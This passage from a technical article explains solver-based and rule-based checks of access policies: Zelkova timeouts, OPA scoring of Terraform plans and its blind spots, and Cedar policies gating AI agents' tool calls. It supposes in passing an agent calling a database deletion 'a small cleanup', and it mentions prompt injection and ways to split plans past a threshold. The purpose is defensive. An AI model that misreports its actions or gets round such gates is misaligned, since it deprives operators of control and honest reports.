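If a check times out, Amazon treats the policy as public. This is the safe choice, but it can lock out legitimate users. One of the tool's settings restricts a public bucket to its owner and AWS services, as Trend Micro explains, so everyone else loses access if the "public" verdict is wrong. In Amazon's example, somebody may be unable to get into their home because their smart lock depends on a check that used to succeed but now times out.

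This can happen even if the lock's owner has changed nothing, because Amazon may have upgraded a solver. Amazon wanted to replace CVC4, one of Zelkova's original solvers, with its successor cvc5, which is better at producing proofs that a program can check. Such proofs matter for "unsatisfiable" answers, which, unlike "satisfiable" ones, don't come with values that anyone can put into the formula to confirm the answer.

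Amazon compared cvc5 with CVC4 on about 15,000 harder queries, with a limit of 30 seconds. cvc5 solved some queries on which CVC4 had timed out, but it also timed out on some that CVC4 had solved, and Amazon considered even one such loss unacceptable. Its engineers fixed the cause of certain timeouts, but CVC4 was still twice as fast on many of the easier queries. Amazon therefore kept CVC4 and ran cvc5 alongside it. As a result, Amazon has to maintain old versions of solvers and make sure that every one of them is correct, since Zelkova accepts whichever answer arrives first. CVC4 was still in use in 2025, when Barnett and colleagues listed it among their solvers.

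In a second experiment, Amazon made five versions of each of the same queries, reordering the parts and renaming the variables. These changes don't affect a formula's meaning, but they affected the run times, more so for cvc5 than for CVC4. Several queries that cvc5 had solved in their original form now timed out. In a check built on a solver, a harmless change in how a program translates the rules can therefore turn a proof into a timeout.

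Some of these failures are avoidable. A correct proof about a policy remains valid as long as the policy and its translation into logic stay the same, so a system that stores earlier results could keep using them when a newer solver times out.

### Checks before deployment

Access Analyzer also offers checks for policies that are not yet in force. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* lists three of them:

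| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| `CheckNoNewAccess` | Does the updated policy allow anything that the existing one doesn't? |
| `CheckAccessNotGranted` | Does the policy allow any of the access on a given list? |
| `CheckNoPublicAccess` | Does the policy make a resource of a given type public? |

The first check is Zelkova's implication under a more familiar name. A developer doesn't need to write a requirement for it, because the policy already in force is the upper bound. In an example from AWS, an updated policy omits a condition, and the check returns `FAIL` even though the list of actions hasn't changed. Customers who want to write a requirement can supply a reference policy in place of the existing one.

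The second check needs only a list of what to forbid. This is much easier to write than policy B from the university example, which had to allow everything else explicitly. The third check, which AWS added in 2024, applies the built-in definition of "public" to other services, such as message queues and databases.

Companies can run these checks automatically whenever a developer submits a policy. Deployment continues if the policy passes; otherwise, the developer revises it. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) describes this process. The checks also work on Terraform plans, which describe proposed infrastructure changes.

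A policy that denies everything would pass all three checks, since they look only for too much access. Barnett and colleagues report that a tool used inside Amazon to review organization-wide policies also checks whether a proposed change would take away permissions that applications need. They also describe a service that sets up resources in customers' accounts. Before it starts, the service uses the solver to check whether the customer's policies allow every action it will need. If they don't, it works with the customer to resolve the conflict. An AI agent about to carry out a plan is in much the same position as this service.

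### Does the problem need a solver?

The 2022 talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* argued that cloud permissions probably don't need Zelkova's formal guarantees. Its speaker still encouraged companies to try such tools, but warned that a verification is only as strong as its specification, and that Zelkova's way of comparing policies makes broad specifications hard to write.

Amazon's data gives the argument some support. Of the 1,387 policies that Backes, Berrueco and colleagues sampled, 88 percent had fewer than ten possible findings, so a program could try every combination. In the experiment with 700,000 policies, about 71.5 percent of the checks were categorized as "trivial", presumably because the preliminary simplification had already settled them.

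The remaining policies in the experiment, about 200,000, did go to a solver. Bouchet and colleagues' simplification follows from a precise definition of what a policy allows, and the solver takes over when the simplification can't settle a case, so the shortcuts are not a reason to drop formal guarantees. A script that searches the policy text might accept the Alice policy because it has many conditions, and people rarely look for problems in a policy that has just passed a check.

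Stedi, which stores and processes business data for its customers, needed a formal guarantee that its own employees could never read that data. In *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023) describe the tool they built on Z3, following Amazon's 2018 paper. The tool checks whether each role in a customer's account has all the permissions in a given set and, separately, whether it has none of them. It labels a role "allowed" if only the first check succeeds, "prohibited" if only the second does, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

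Stedi ran the tool with a set of two permissions, to read any file and to write any file. The engineers expected three allowed roles and no inconclusive ones. The tool found those three, but also one inconclusive role, which could read every file but couldn't write any. Jeon and colleagues attribute the inconclusive label to insufficient evidence, although the solver had settled both checks. Read access is what matters for confidentiality, and a query about reading alone would have returned "allowed" for this role.

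This is good evidence for checking every role systematically, but weaker evidence for using a solver, since a text search for read permissions would probably have found the same role. Stedi's tool also has serious gaps. It handles neither conditions nor policies attached to the data, and it doesn't explain why a role is inconclusive. Ignoring conditions can make such a tool unsound, because it treats a conditional deny rule as if it always applied and so misses access that the real policy grants. On 1,000 generated policies the median run time was 58 milliseconds, but the slowest took more than 12 seconds, and the engineers had seen cases that took a minute or more.

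The talk is therefore right that many policies don't need a solver, including the shop's, which has twelve combinations. A solver becomes worthwhile when the list of combinations gets too long, or when the tool must accept any policy its users write.

### Findings for an agent's policy

The same algorithm can summarize what an agent may do. Take the shop's refund policy before anyone repaired rule D1. From the tests in its rules, such as "amount at most 200", the algorithm produces two findings:

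- `support-bot` can give refunds of at most 200 dollars.
- `support-bot` can give refunds for damaged goods.

A manager might notice that the second finding has no limit, but the repaired policy produces the same two findings. That policy sets its limit with a deny rule, and findings without negations can't express "damaged, but not above 500".

The remedy is to give the algorithm one more test, "amount at most 500". Backes and colleagues' method accepts extra tests as long as, for any two tests of the same fact, either they don't overlap or one contains the other. The second finding for the repaired policy then becomes "at most 500 dollars, for damaged goods". The original policy produces a third finding, "above 500 dollars, for damaged goods", which the managers can quickly reject. Somebody who knows the organization's limits has to choose these tests, which brings back a little of the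 specification work.

The designer can also write other questions once and build them in for all tools, as Amazon did with "public". One such question, suggested by the Alice policy, is whether a permission depends only on facts that the agent or the customer controls. Rule A2 fails this test because `support-bot` writes the reason itself. The designer could require that the reason come from the order record, and the managers wouldn't have to write any logic.

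The analysis also has to run again when a tool changes, even if the policy stays the same. For example, the shop's 500-dollar limit stopped holding when the shop added gift cards.

Finally, the designer has to decide in advance what happens when the solver returns "unknown". The smart lock is at risk because a failed analysis affects live access. An agent's gate can avoid this if the solver checks only proposed policies and an ordinary policy engine decides each call. A timeout then blocks the new policy while the old one stays in force. This would be a bad rule in an emergency where the old policy is the problem. But a change that only adds deny rules can't grant new access, so the gate can accept it without waiting for a proof.

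## Checking infrastructure changes with Open Policy Agent

Open Policy Agent (OPA), the open-source policy engine from the first section, checks one case at a time without a solver. Companies use it on both single requests and whole plans. For example, when an engineer proposes changes to a company's servers, OPA can check the full list and reject it before any change takes effect.

### Rules, input and decisions

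A program that needs a decision sends Open Policy Agent (OPA) an input document in JSON, a text format for nested data. OPA can also store data, such as a table of employees and their roles. It evaluates rules written in a language called Rego against both and returns the result. The result can have any structure, so a decision can be a list of problems as well as a yes or no.

An example in its documentation checks an inventory of five servers. No server may offer telnet, an old and insecure protocol, and no server that the internet can reach may offer unencrypted http. The rule against telnet reads:

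```
violation contains server.id if {
    some server in input.servers
    "telnet" in server.protocols
}
```

The line with `some` goes through all the servers, and the rule collects the names of those that satisfy the next line. All conditions inside a rule must hold, but when several rules have the same name, satisfying any one of them is enough. With a second `violation` rule for http, OPA returns two names: `busybox`, which offers telnet, and `ci`, which offers http and has a port on a public network.

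If a rule refers to a field that the input lacks, OPA treats the value as "undefined", which differs from false, and the rule doesn't match. OPA doesn't report an error. Policy writers therefore accompany allow rules with a line such as `default allow := false`, which turns an undefined result into a refusal. A list of violations has no such protection, because it is empty both when every server complies and when the input has no `servers` field.

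OPA often runs inside Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. Orca Security's *What is Open Policy Agent* explains that a component called Gatekeeper applies Rego rules to each request to create or change something before Kubernetes accepts it. Typical rules reject programs with excessive privileges or require certain labels. Conftest, a command-line tool, checks configuration files against Rego rules in a build pipeline, the automated steps that follow when an engineer submits a change.

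### Scoring a Terraform plan

Terraform, made by the company HashiCorp, manages servers, networks and other cloud resources. Engineers describe the infrastructure they want in text files, and Terraform works out what to create, modify or delete. A check with OPA takes four steps:

1. `terraform plan --out tfplan.binary` computes the changes and saves them in a file.
2. `terraform show -json tfplan.binary > tfplan.json` exports the plan as JSON.
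3. `opa exec` evaluates the Rego rules over the JSON and returns a decision.
4. If the decision is favorable, `terraform apply tfplan.binary` carries out the saved plan.

The rules mostly read the `resource_changes` part of the JSON. For every resource that Terraform will act on, this part gives the type, the actions (such as "create" or "delete"), and the values before and after the change.

The example policy in Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* tutorial approves small changes automatically and leaves large ones to people. It measures size by giving each change a weight and adding up the weights. The auto-scaling group in the table is a set of servers that AWS enlarges or shrinks with demand.

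| Resource type | Create | Delete | Modify |
|---|---|---|---|
| auto-scaling group | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| single server | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The policy approves a plan that scores below 30 and doesn't touch IAM, the AWS service that manages permissions. The tutorial's first plan creates one group, one server and a template for the group's servers. The template has no weight, so the plan scores 10 + 1 = 11 and passes. A larger plan with three groups and one server scores 3 × 10 + 1 = 31, so OPA refuses it.

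Deletions add more points than creations. A plan that creates one group and two servers and deletes one old server scores 10 + 2 + 10 = 22. Deleting a second server raises the score to 32, which is over the limit. Deleting a single group adds 100 points, so it always needs a person's approval. Terraform lists replacing a server as a deletion and a creation, which together add 11 points, so the policy approves two replacements but not three.

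The policy scores each plan on its own, so an engineer can get around the threshold by splitting a change into two plans. The tutorial's larger configuration contains everything in the smaller one. If the engineer applies the smaller one first, that plan scores 11 points, and the second plan only has to create the two remaining groups, which score 20. Both plans pass, although a single plan with the same changes would fail.

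### Applying the plan that OPA checked

The fourth step uses the saved file because `terraform apply` would otherwise compute a new plan, which may differ from the one that OPA approved. Terraform accepts no further planning options with a saved plan. HashiCorp's *Command: apply* explains that the file already contains the final results of those decisions. When Terraform saves a plan, it prints the command to run "to perform exactly these actions".

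OPA evaluates the JSON export, but Terraform applies the binary plan file. Anyone who can replace that file after the check can make Terraform apply a plan that OPA never evaluated. The pipeline should produce the export itself, store the plan file where the change's author can't overwrite it, and confirm before applying it that its cryptographic hash hasn't changed since the check.

Terraform also checks that its state, the record it keeps of the resources it manages, hasn't changed since the plan was made. It gives each new version of the state a higher serial number, and the saved plan includes the serial number of the version it was based on. An answer on HashiCorp's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains that Terraform compares this number with the latest one before it applies the plan. If another engineer has applied a change since the plan was made, Terraform stops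 with the error "Saved plan is stale".

The remedy is to make a new plan. *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, from the same forum, suggests printing the old and new plans as text and comparing them. OPA has to check the new plan, however small the difference. A plan that fails halfway also has to be replaced and the new one checked, because some of its changes are already in place. The user in *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)* got the error for a plan that had failed this way.

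### Changes made outside the pipeline

The serial number reflects only changes that Terraform recorded. If an administrator opens a firewall port by hand in the cloud provider's web console, the state stays the same, and Terraform will still apply a plan it computed earlier. Applying the plan soon after computing it reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The manual change usually shows up in the next plan. According to IBM's *New Feature*, Terraform has reported since version 0.15.4 that objects "have changed outside of Terraform", while earlier versions updated the state silently. Terraform then plans to change the resource back to match the configuration. This is useful if the manual change was a mistake, but if it was an emergency repair, applying the next routine plan will undo it, and the scoring policy counts this as at most one point.

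For such cases, HashiCorp recommends reviewing who has access. A company can write its cloud access policies so that only the pipeline may change these resources, and use a tool such as Zelkova to check whether the policies achieve this. Resources that someone created by hand never appear in a Terraform plan. To find them, the company can regularly run the same kind of Rego rules over an inventory of all its cloud resources.

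The plan can also be wrong if Terraform's credentials lack permission to read a resource. Some cloud services return "not found" in that case, so Terraform plans to create a resource that already exists. Granting the read permission fixes this.

### Values that are missing from the plan

Some values don't exist until Terraform applies the plan. In the tutorial's first plan, 28 attributes of the new server are unknown, including its network address and whether it will have a public one. Terraform leaves them out of the planned values and marks them as `true` in a separate section, `after_unknown`.

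Suppose a company wants no servers with public addresses and writes this rule:

```
deny contains r.address if {
    some r in input.resource_changes
    r.type == "aws_instance"
    r.change.after.associate_public_ip_address == true
}
```

The last line refers to a field that is missing from the tutorial's plan. Its value is therefore undefined, the rule doesn't match, and OPA reports no problem, even though AWS may well give the server a public address. A second `deny` rule with `after_unknown` in place of `after` catches this case by refusing servers for which the value is still unknown. The engineer can then set the attribute to `false` in the configuration, which makes it known in the plan. This doesn't work for values that only AWS can assign, such as an identifier, so a rule about those has to run after the change.

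Unknown values can also make a plan look larger than it is. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes a plan that lists two changes when Terraform makes only one. Terraform had to reread some data while applying the plan, and the data had not changed. This error is on the safe side, but it can push a harmless plan over the check's threshold.

### Rules that match nothing

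A more dangerous kind of failure gives no sign, and the tutorial's own policy contains an example. The policy looks for IAM changes by comparing each resource type with the exact text `aws_iam`. Terraform's types have longer names, such as `aws_iam_role`, so the comparison never matches. A plan that creates a role with full administrator rights scores zero, counts as not touching IAM, and passes.

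Changes to resource types without a weight pass in the same way. The policy gives weights only to groups and servers, so deleting the company's main database adds nothing to the score. The policy even approves a document that isn't a plan, because it finds no changes to count. An engineer could easily cause this by following the tutorial's suggestion to send the user's name along with the plan, which moves the plan one level down in the JSON. If the engineer forgets to adapt the rules, OPA approves every plan from then on.

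Another rule in the tutorial rejects firewall settings whose description contains "HTTP". A change that opens the same port passes if the engineer describes it as "web traffic", just as a false claim of damage passes the refund policy.

Several measures help against such failures:

- The IAM rule can test whether the type begins with `aws_iam_`.
- The scoring policy can refuse any type that has no weight, and any input without a `resource_changes` field.
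- Each rule can have tests with plans that it must reject. Tessl's *Infrastructure as Code* recommends writing mock plans for this purpose, and checking both "create" and "update" actions.

Mock plans alone wouldn't have exposed the IAM mistake if their author had also used the type `aws_iam`, so at least one test should use JSON exported by Terraform. Regal, a tool that flags common mistakes in Rego, probably wouldn't catch the mistake either, because a comparison with a nonexistent type is still valid Rego.

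Finally, the pipeline has to interpret the decision correctly. With the `--fail` flag, OPA's `opa eval` command signals failure if the result is undefined. The scoring policy returns false for a rejected plan, and because false is a defined result, a pipeline that relies on this flag continues. With `--fail-defined`, the command signals failure if there is any result, which suits a list of violations. But with that flag, a plan passes if the rule name is misspelled, because the result is undefined.

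### Questions about every plan

Testing can find some of these holes, but ordinary evaluation only ever covers the plans that someone tries. A solver could answer the general question if somebody translated the scoring policy into a formula. Let *c*, *d* and *m* be the numbers of creations, deletions and modifications, with the index *g* for groups and *s* for servers. A plan can pass only if

10*c*<sub>g</sub> + 100*d*<sub>g</sub> + *m*<sub>g</sub> + *c*<sub>s</sub> + 10*d*<sub>s</sub> + *m*<sub>s</sub> < 30

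None of these numbers can be negative, so a solver can prove that no approved plan deletes a group or more than two servers. The solver would find a counterexample to the claim that no approved plan deletes a database, because the formula doesn't include databases.

This translation omits the Rego code that counts the entries in a list of any length, which is the difficult part. Zelkova is fast partly because AWS access policies have no loops or arithmetic. But the scoring policy iterates over lists, multiplies and adds, and other Rego policies can call a large library of functions on text and numbers.

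OPA goes partway with a feature called partial evaluation. The caller marks some inputs as unknown, and OPA evaluates everything else and returns the conditions that remain. In Open Policy Agent's *Evaluating a Data Filter Policy*, a user called dana with a low budget looks for products. One rule requires a budget that isn't low, so OPA drops it. The other rules permit a product if it belongs to dana and costs less than 500, or if it is free. OPA can turn these conditions into a database query that fetches only the permitted rows.

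The same feature could help when an agent's plan is missing a value. Suppose `support-bot` plans a refund for a damaged lamp before it has looked up the price. If the amount is marked as unknown, partial evaluation reduces the repaired refund policy to the condition "not above 500". A gate could store this condition and check the price against it once the price is known. Partial evaluation doesn't determine whether any amount can satisfy the remaining conditions, or whether all amounts do. That would require passing the conditions to a solver.

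The feature also has limits. For policies that become database queries, Open Policy Agent's *Writing valid Data Filtering Policies* excludes `default`, `every` and most built-in functions on unknown values, as well as `not` in front of another rule, so the shop would have to repeat its 500-dollar limit in each allow rule instead of keeping it as a separate deny rule.

OPA's developers introduced partial evaluation to speed up decisions. Open Policy Agent's *Partial Evaluation* reports a benchmark with 2,000 roles in which the technique cut the time for a decision from 45 milliseconds to 0.06 milliseconds, after 32 seconds of preparation.

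### Solvers for similar languages

Little research uses a solver to analyze Rego itself. *ControlsDSL* (Alair, Basu and colleagues, 2026) lists Rego among the languages that offer no formal check of whether two versions of a rule are equivalent. Cedar was designed for such analysis, and its tools produce a counterexample when two sets of policies differ (*Cedar*, 2024).

ControlsDSL is a language for rules about cloud configurations. AWS uses it for 397 checks, which together run more than a billion times a day. A rule can require a condition to hold for every item in a list, as the rule against telnet does. The language excludes recursion and unbounded loops so that a solver can handle the rules. If a field is missing, the condition that tests it is false and the configuration fails the check, whereas a Rego deny rule would let it pass.

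The analysis took a median of 20 milliseconds on 86 checks that Amazon had translated from Python or Java. Five percent took longer than about 20 seconds, and the slowest took 24 minutes. The solver also compared old and new versions of these checks. One original check assumed that a list of identifiers contained no duplicates. The rule didn't state this assumption, so the solver returned a list with duplicates as a counterexample, and the engineers added the assumption to the rule. These results suggest that a solver can handle rules over nested configuration data if the language is narrow enough, but that it is sometimes too slow for someone waiting for the result.

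Engineers can also write Kubernetes admission rules in CEL (Common Expression Language), a general-purpose language for conditions. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a verifier for CEL based on Z3. Google intends it partly for rules that AI agents write. In one example, a policy should admit privileged programs to production only with approval or at an administrator's request, but an earlier rule admits all of them. The verifier returns a request that the policy would wrongly admit, with neither approval nor administrator rights. If a possible problem depends on a function that the verifier can't translate, the verifier reports "Inconclusive" to avoid stopping the pipeline with a false alarm. As with Zelkova's "unknown", a pipeline that stops only for violations will let such rules through.

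*Policy as Code, Policy as Type* (2025) expresses each policy as a type in a strongly typed programming language, without using a solver. The code that checks a request compiles only if it proves that it has enforced the policy.

### Terraform plans and agents' plans

A Terraform plan and an agent's plan both list actions that nobody has carried out yet, and both can contain unknown values. They differ in ways that affect how much a check can establish:

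| | Terraform plan | Agent's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who generates it | Terraform computes it from the configuration and the state | a language model writes it |
| What each step contains | the resource's known values before and after | a function name and its arguments |
| Branches | none | often, depending on earlier results |
| What runs after the check | the saved file | whatever the model proposes next, unless a gate prevents it |

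Terraform generates the list of changes itself, whether an engineer or an AI agent edited the configuration files. If an agent's edit would delete a database, the deletion appears in `resource_changes`, even if the agent described the edit as a small cleanup. A company can therefore use its existing check on an agent's edits, as long as the agent can't change the rules or access the cloud another way.

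Most tools that AI agents call have no equivalent of Terraform's planning step. A call to `refund` shows the amount and the order number, but not whether the tool also closes the complaint or emails the customer. To check a plan's effects, somebody has to write a tool contract for each tool, stating what must be true before the call and what will be true afterwards. A wrong contract undermines the check much as the wrong type name `aws_iam` does.

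Even a complete list of a plan's effects may not be enough to decide whether the plan is acceptable. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the example of deleting a directory, which may be safe only if other backups exist and can be restored. A rule can require proof of such a backup, but the proof has to come from outside the plan.

Plans with branches take more work to check, because the check has to cover each path the agent might take. Terraform's way of tying execution to the approved plan is easier to copy. A program outside the model can store the approved calls and run only those, filling in missing values as results arrive. To do anything else, the agent has to submit a new plan, as an engineer does when Terraform reports that the saved plan is stale.

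## Writing and analysing tool permissions for agents in Cedar

Cedar is a policy language that AWS designed so that solvers could analyse its policies. AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023) announced Cedar's release on May 10, 2023. Since December 2025, AWS has also used it to control which tools an AI agent may call. A company that writes its agents' permissions in Cedar gets both kinds of check described in the first section, one on the policy and one on each call.

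### Permit and forbid

A Cedar rule starts with `permit` or `forbid`, then names the principals, actions and resources it covers, and may add conditions. The conditions can read attributes of the principal and the resource, as well as a record called `context` with further facts about the request. In Cedar, the shop's repaired refund policy might look like this:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"support-bot", action == Action::"refund", resource)
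when { context.input.amount <= 200 };

permit (principal == Agent::"support-bot", action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.reason == "damaged" };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 };
```

Cedar combines rules in the same way as AWS's cloud policies. It denies requests by default, and `forbid` overrides `permit`. The order of the rules doesn't matter, because evaluating one rule can't change anything that another rule reads.

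A rule can also fail with an error. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the engine then ignores that rule and decides using the others. Ignoring a `permit` rule can only reduce access, but ignoring a `forbid` rule can increase it. Suppose the amount is optional, and the refund tool pays back the full price if a call omits it. `support-bot` requests a refund for a damaged 2,000-dollar chandelier without giving an amount. The `forbid` rule fails because it has no amount to compare with 500. The `permit` rule for damaged goods still matches, so the engine allows the refund.

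Cedar's validator catches this mistake before the policy takes effect. It compares each rule with a schema, which lists the possible actions and the data that comes with each, and it rejects any rule that reads an optional value without first testing that the value exists. The author might respond by changing the condition to `context.input has amount && context.input.amount > 500`. The validator accepts this version, but the hole remains, since the rule still doesn't match when the amount is missing. A safe rule forbids refunds *unless* the call meets the limit:

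```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
unless { context.input has amount && context.input.amount <= 500 };
```

### How Cedar becomes a formula

Cedar leaves out many language features to make analysis possible. According to Cutler and colleagues' *Cedar*, the research paper on the language, policies have no general loops or side effects. They can match text against wildcards and add and subtract whole numbers, but they can multiply only by a constant. They can test whether a set contains a value, but they can't apply an arbitrary condition to every item in a list. The Terraform scoring policy from the previous section, which counts and weighs changes, therefore has no direct equivalent in Cedar.

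The translator, which Cutler and colleagues call the symbolic compiler, turns each part of a request into an unknown of the type the schema gives. Whole numbers become 64-bit numbers, and an optional argument becomes either "none" or a value, so the solver always checks the case in which the argument is missing. Zelkova does the same with a separate variable for "source exists". The compiler also treats the application's own data, such as who belongs to which team, as unknown. A proof then holds for every request and for any data that fits the schema.

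Treating the data as unknown can cause false alarms when groups are nested. Cedar lets teams contain other teams, as long as no team ends up inside itself. No real data can therefore satisfy a condition that requires team A to be in team B and team B to be in team A. But a solver that isn't given the rule about teams will find impossible data that satisfies the condition, and report a problem that can't occur. Stating the rule for all teams would fix this, but formulas with "for all" can make a solver run forever. The compiler instead states the rule only for the teams and other entities that the policy refers to. There are finitely many of these, and evaluating the policy involves no others.

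The resulting encoding is sound and complete. If the solver reports that two policies are equivalent, they agree on every request that fits the schema, and if it reports a difference, a request that shows the difference exists. The formulas are also decidable, so some procedure always reaches an answer, though it may take too long in practice. The compiler can translate every validated policy, so the analysis never returns "unknown" because of something it can't translate, as Zelkova can.

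In 2024 the proof of these properties existed only on paper. *SymCert* later presented a compiler with a proof in Lean, which checks every step by computer, and verified five analyses that AWS uses in a Cedar service. The engine that decides live requests is a separate program. AWS tests it against a Lean model of Cedar on large numbers of random inputs, and had found nearly two dozen bugs this way by 2024. Like Barnett and colleagues' comparison for the AWS authorization engine, this testing is strong evidence about the running code but not a proof.

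Cutler and colleagues timed the analysis on three sample applications. They rewrote each application's policies twice, once correctly and once with a mistake, and used the solver to check whether the old and new versions were equivalent. Median times for translating and solving ranged from 45 to 134 milliseconds. These applications have small policies, so the figures don't show how the analysis would perform on a company's policy with hundreds of rules.

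### Cedar and Rego

Open Policy Agent's language, Rego, makes the opposite trade. It can express more than Cedar, and is harder to analyze.

| | Cedar | Rego |
|---|---|---|
| Result | allow or deny | any structured value |
| Permit and forbid rules in conflict | forbid always wins | the author decides and writes the logic |
| Lists | tests for membership | rules can go through every item |
| Groups inside groups | part of the language | a library function, or preparation of the data |
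| Are two policies equivalent? | a solver can decide | no general method for Datalog, on which Rego builds |

The last row needs a caveat. Equivalence is undecidable for Datalog, an older query language, so no program can correctly determine for every pair of Datalog programs whether they are equivalent. Cutler and colleagues conclude that an analyzer for Rego would be difficult to build. But a restricted part of Rego might be manageable to analyze, as AWS's ControlsDSL shows for other rules over nested data.

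The paper also found Cedar 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, on average, at deciding requests. The comparison may favour Cedar, since most of the paper's authors work or worked at Amazon and all three test applications use groups inside groups, which Cedar supports directly. On one application, Rego's median time rose from 76 to 676 microseconds as the data grew, while Cedar's rose from 4 to 5. The difference would matter little for most agents, because even 676 microseconds is negligible next to the time a language model takes to write a tool call.

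The better reason to choose Cedar for an agent's permissions is that its policies can be analysed automatically. A company that needs a rule about every item in an order could write that rule in Rego or have the tool enforce it, and write its other rules in Cedar.

### From a tool description to a decision

AWS's product for this purpose is Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, part of a service for running agents. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how it works:

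1. The company connects its tools to a gateway, which sits between the agent and the tools.
2. A program reads the tool descriptions, in the format of the Model Context Protocol, and generates a Cedar schema from them. The schema has an action for each tool, and the tool's parameters become data that rules can test.
3. An administrator writes rules in Cedar or describes them in English for a language model to translate, which can introduce errors. The validator checks the rules against the schema, and a solver looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions.
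4. The administrator attaches the policies to the gateway. The solver now analyzes them together, and if it finds a logical error, the operation fails and returns a description of the problem.
5. When the agent asks which tools exist, the gateway leaves out those that the policies would always deny.
6. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway turns the call into a request. The policy engine evaluates it, and the gateway forwards the call only if the answer is "allow".

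The solver runs only in steps 3 and 4, where it checks the policy over all possible requests. It doesn't check the agent's plan or individual calls. In step 6, the engine evaluates the rules on the values it receives without using the solver, so a solver timeout can't block a customer's refund.

AWS's *Policy Overview* gives an example of step 6. A user called `refund-agent` asks to refund 450 dollars on order 12345. The request reaches the gateway with an identity token, which supplies the principal and facts about it, such as a role. The tool's name becomes the action, and the arguments go into `context`. The resource is the gateway, not the order, so a rule about particular orders has to test the order number as an argument. The policy allows this user refunds below 500 dollars, so the engine allows the call.

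Administrators can try out a policy in a mode where the gateway logs the policy's decisions but blocks nothing. This is a useful precaution, because a missing `permit` rule would otherwise stop the agent from doing its job.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced a preview of the product on December 2, 2025, and *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its general release on March 3, 2026. On June 17, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced filters for sensitive data and for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text an agent reads). A policy can refuse a call if a filter gives it a high score, but the solver can't help if the filter gives an attack a low score. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock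 AgentCore*, the product became available in AWS's cloud region for US government workloads in August.

### Tools the agent never sees

The gateway uses partial evaluation to decide which tools to hide in step 5. It evaluates the policies with the requester's identity filled in and the arguments left unknown. Open Policy Agent uses the same technique to turn policies into database queries.

In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits bulk discounts for Platinum customers who order at least 50 items. For a Gold customer, the test for "Platinum" fails, so no quantity could make the rule match. If no other rule permits the discount, the gateway omits the discount tool from the list. For a Platinum customer, the result depends on the quantity, so the tool stays on the list.

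Hiding tools mainly saves the agent from planning around something it can't use. AWS argues that it eliminates a class of risk, because a model can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists, but this seems too strong. A model could learn a hidden tool's name from a document or an attacker's message, or guess it, and the engine would then have to deny the call.

Some useless tools stay on the list, because partial evaluation doesn't detect contradictions such as an amount that must be both below 100 and above 500.

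### Four mistakes and the questions that expose them

AWS illustrates the solver's role with four policies for an online shop. Each contains a mistake that a human reviewer or a language model drafting rules could easily make.

| Policy | Question for the solver | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| permits a refund if the customer's tier is Gold *and* Platinum | Does the rule match any request? | no |
| permits a discount if the quantity is at least 100 *or* below 100 | Is there a discount request that the rule doesn't match? | no |
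| permits small refunds for Gold customers, but forbids all refunds below 500 dollars for Gold and Platinum | Does the `permit` rule match any request that the `forbid` rule doesn't? | no |
| adds a condition to an exception for limited-edition products | Does the new policy allow a request that the old one denied? | yes |

This rule requires a customer's tier to be Gold and Platinum, where "or" was intended. A customer has only one tier, so the formula tier = "Gold" ∧ tier = "Platinum" is unsatisfiable, and the rule never permits a refund. The mistake gives nobody too much access, but it would confuse customers and staff until somebody reread the rule.

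**Any quantity.** Here the solver looks for a quantity that is neither at least 100 nor below 100. None exists, so every user can get the discount on any order. The condition about Platinum customers makes the rule look selective but has no effect. This check finds only rules that permit *everything*. If the quantity condition were "at least 100 or below 99", the rule would not match an order of exactly 99 items, so the solver would report no problem.

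**The `forbid` rule cancels the `permit` rule.** The `permit` rule covers Gold customers' refunds below 100 dollars. These refunds are also below 500 dollars, so the `forbid` rule matches them too and overrides the `permit` rule. Analyzing each rule alone doesn't reveal the problem, so step 4 examines the whole set. The `forbid` rule blocks small refunds but not large ones, so its author may have written "below" instead of "above". The solver can show that the rules conflict, but someone who knows the shop has to decide which one is wrong.

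**An edit that looks stricter.** The old policy permits discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited-edition products. The new one makes the exception apply only if the order also exceeds 200 items. An extra condition usually makes a rule narrower, but this one narrows an exception and so widens the permission. With *q* for the quantity and *L* for "includes limited-edition products", the two versions are:

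- old: *q* ≥ 50 ∧ ¬*L*
- new: *q* ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(*L* ∧ *q* > 200)

The solver searches for a request that satisfies the new formula but not the old one. Such a request must have *L* true and *q* between 50 and 200. AWS's example is an order of 73 limited-edition items. The solver finds no request that satisfies the old formula but not the new one, so the analysis reports that the new policy is more permissive for discounts. It also reports that the refund rule in the same policy is unchanged in effect. Zelkova makes the same comparison for cloud policies.

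### Limits that nobody has stated

None of these four questions would have exposed the gift-card hole in the shop's original refund policy. Every rule in that policy matched some requests, no rule matched all of them, and the deny rule didn't cancel either allow rule. Comparing versions wouldn't have helped, because nobody had edited the policy.

To find the hole, the managers have to state their limit. As with Zelkova, they can write it as a second policy that serves only for comparison:

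```
permit (principal, action, resource)
unless { action == Action::"refund" && context.input.amount > 500 };
```

This policy denies only refunds above 500 dollars, so comparing the original refund policy with it would expose the hole. The validator accepts the condition even though other tools may have no `amount` parameter, because the condition tests the action first.

AWS has published two tools for such comparisons, the symbolic compiler and a command-line program (AWS News, *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, 2025). A company can run the program whenever someone changes the policy or a tool, even if its agents don't use AWS's gateway.

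### Signed facts and arguments from the model

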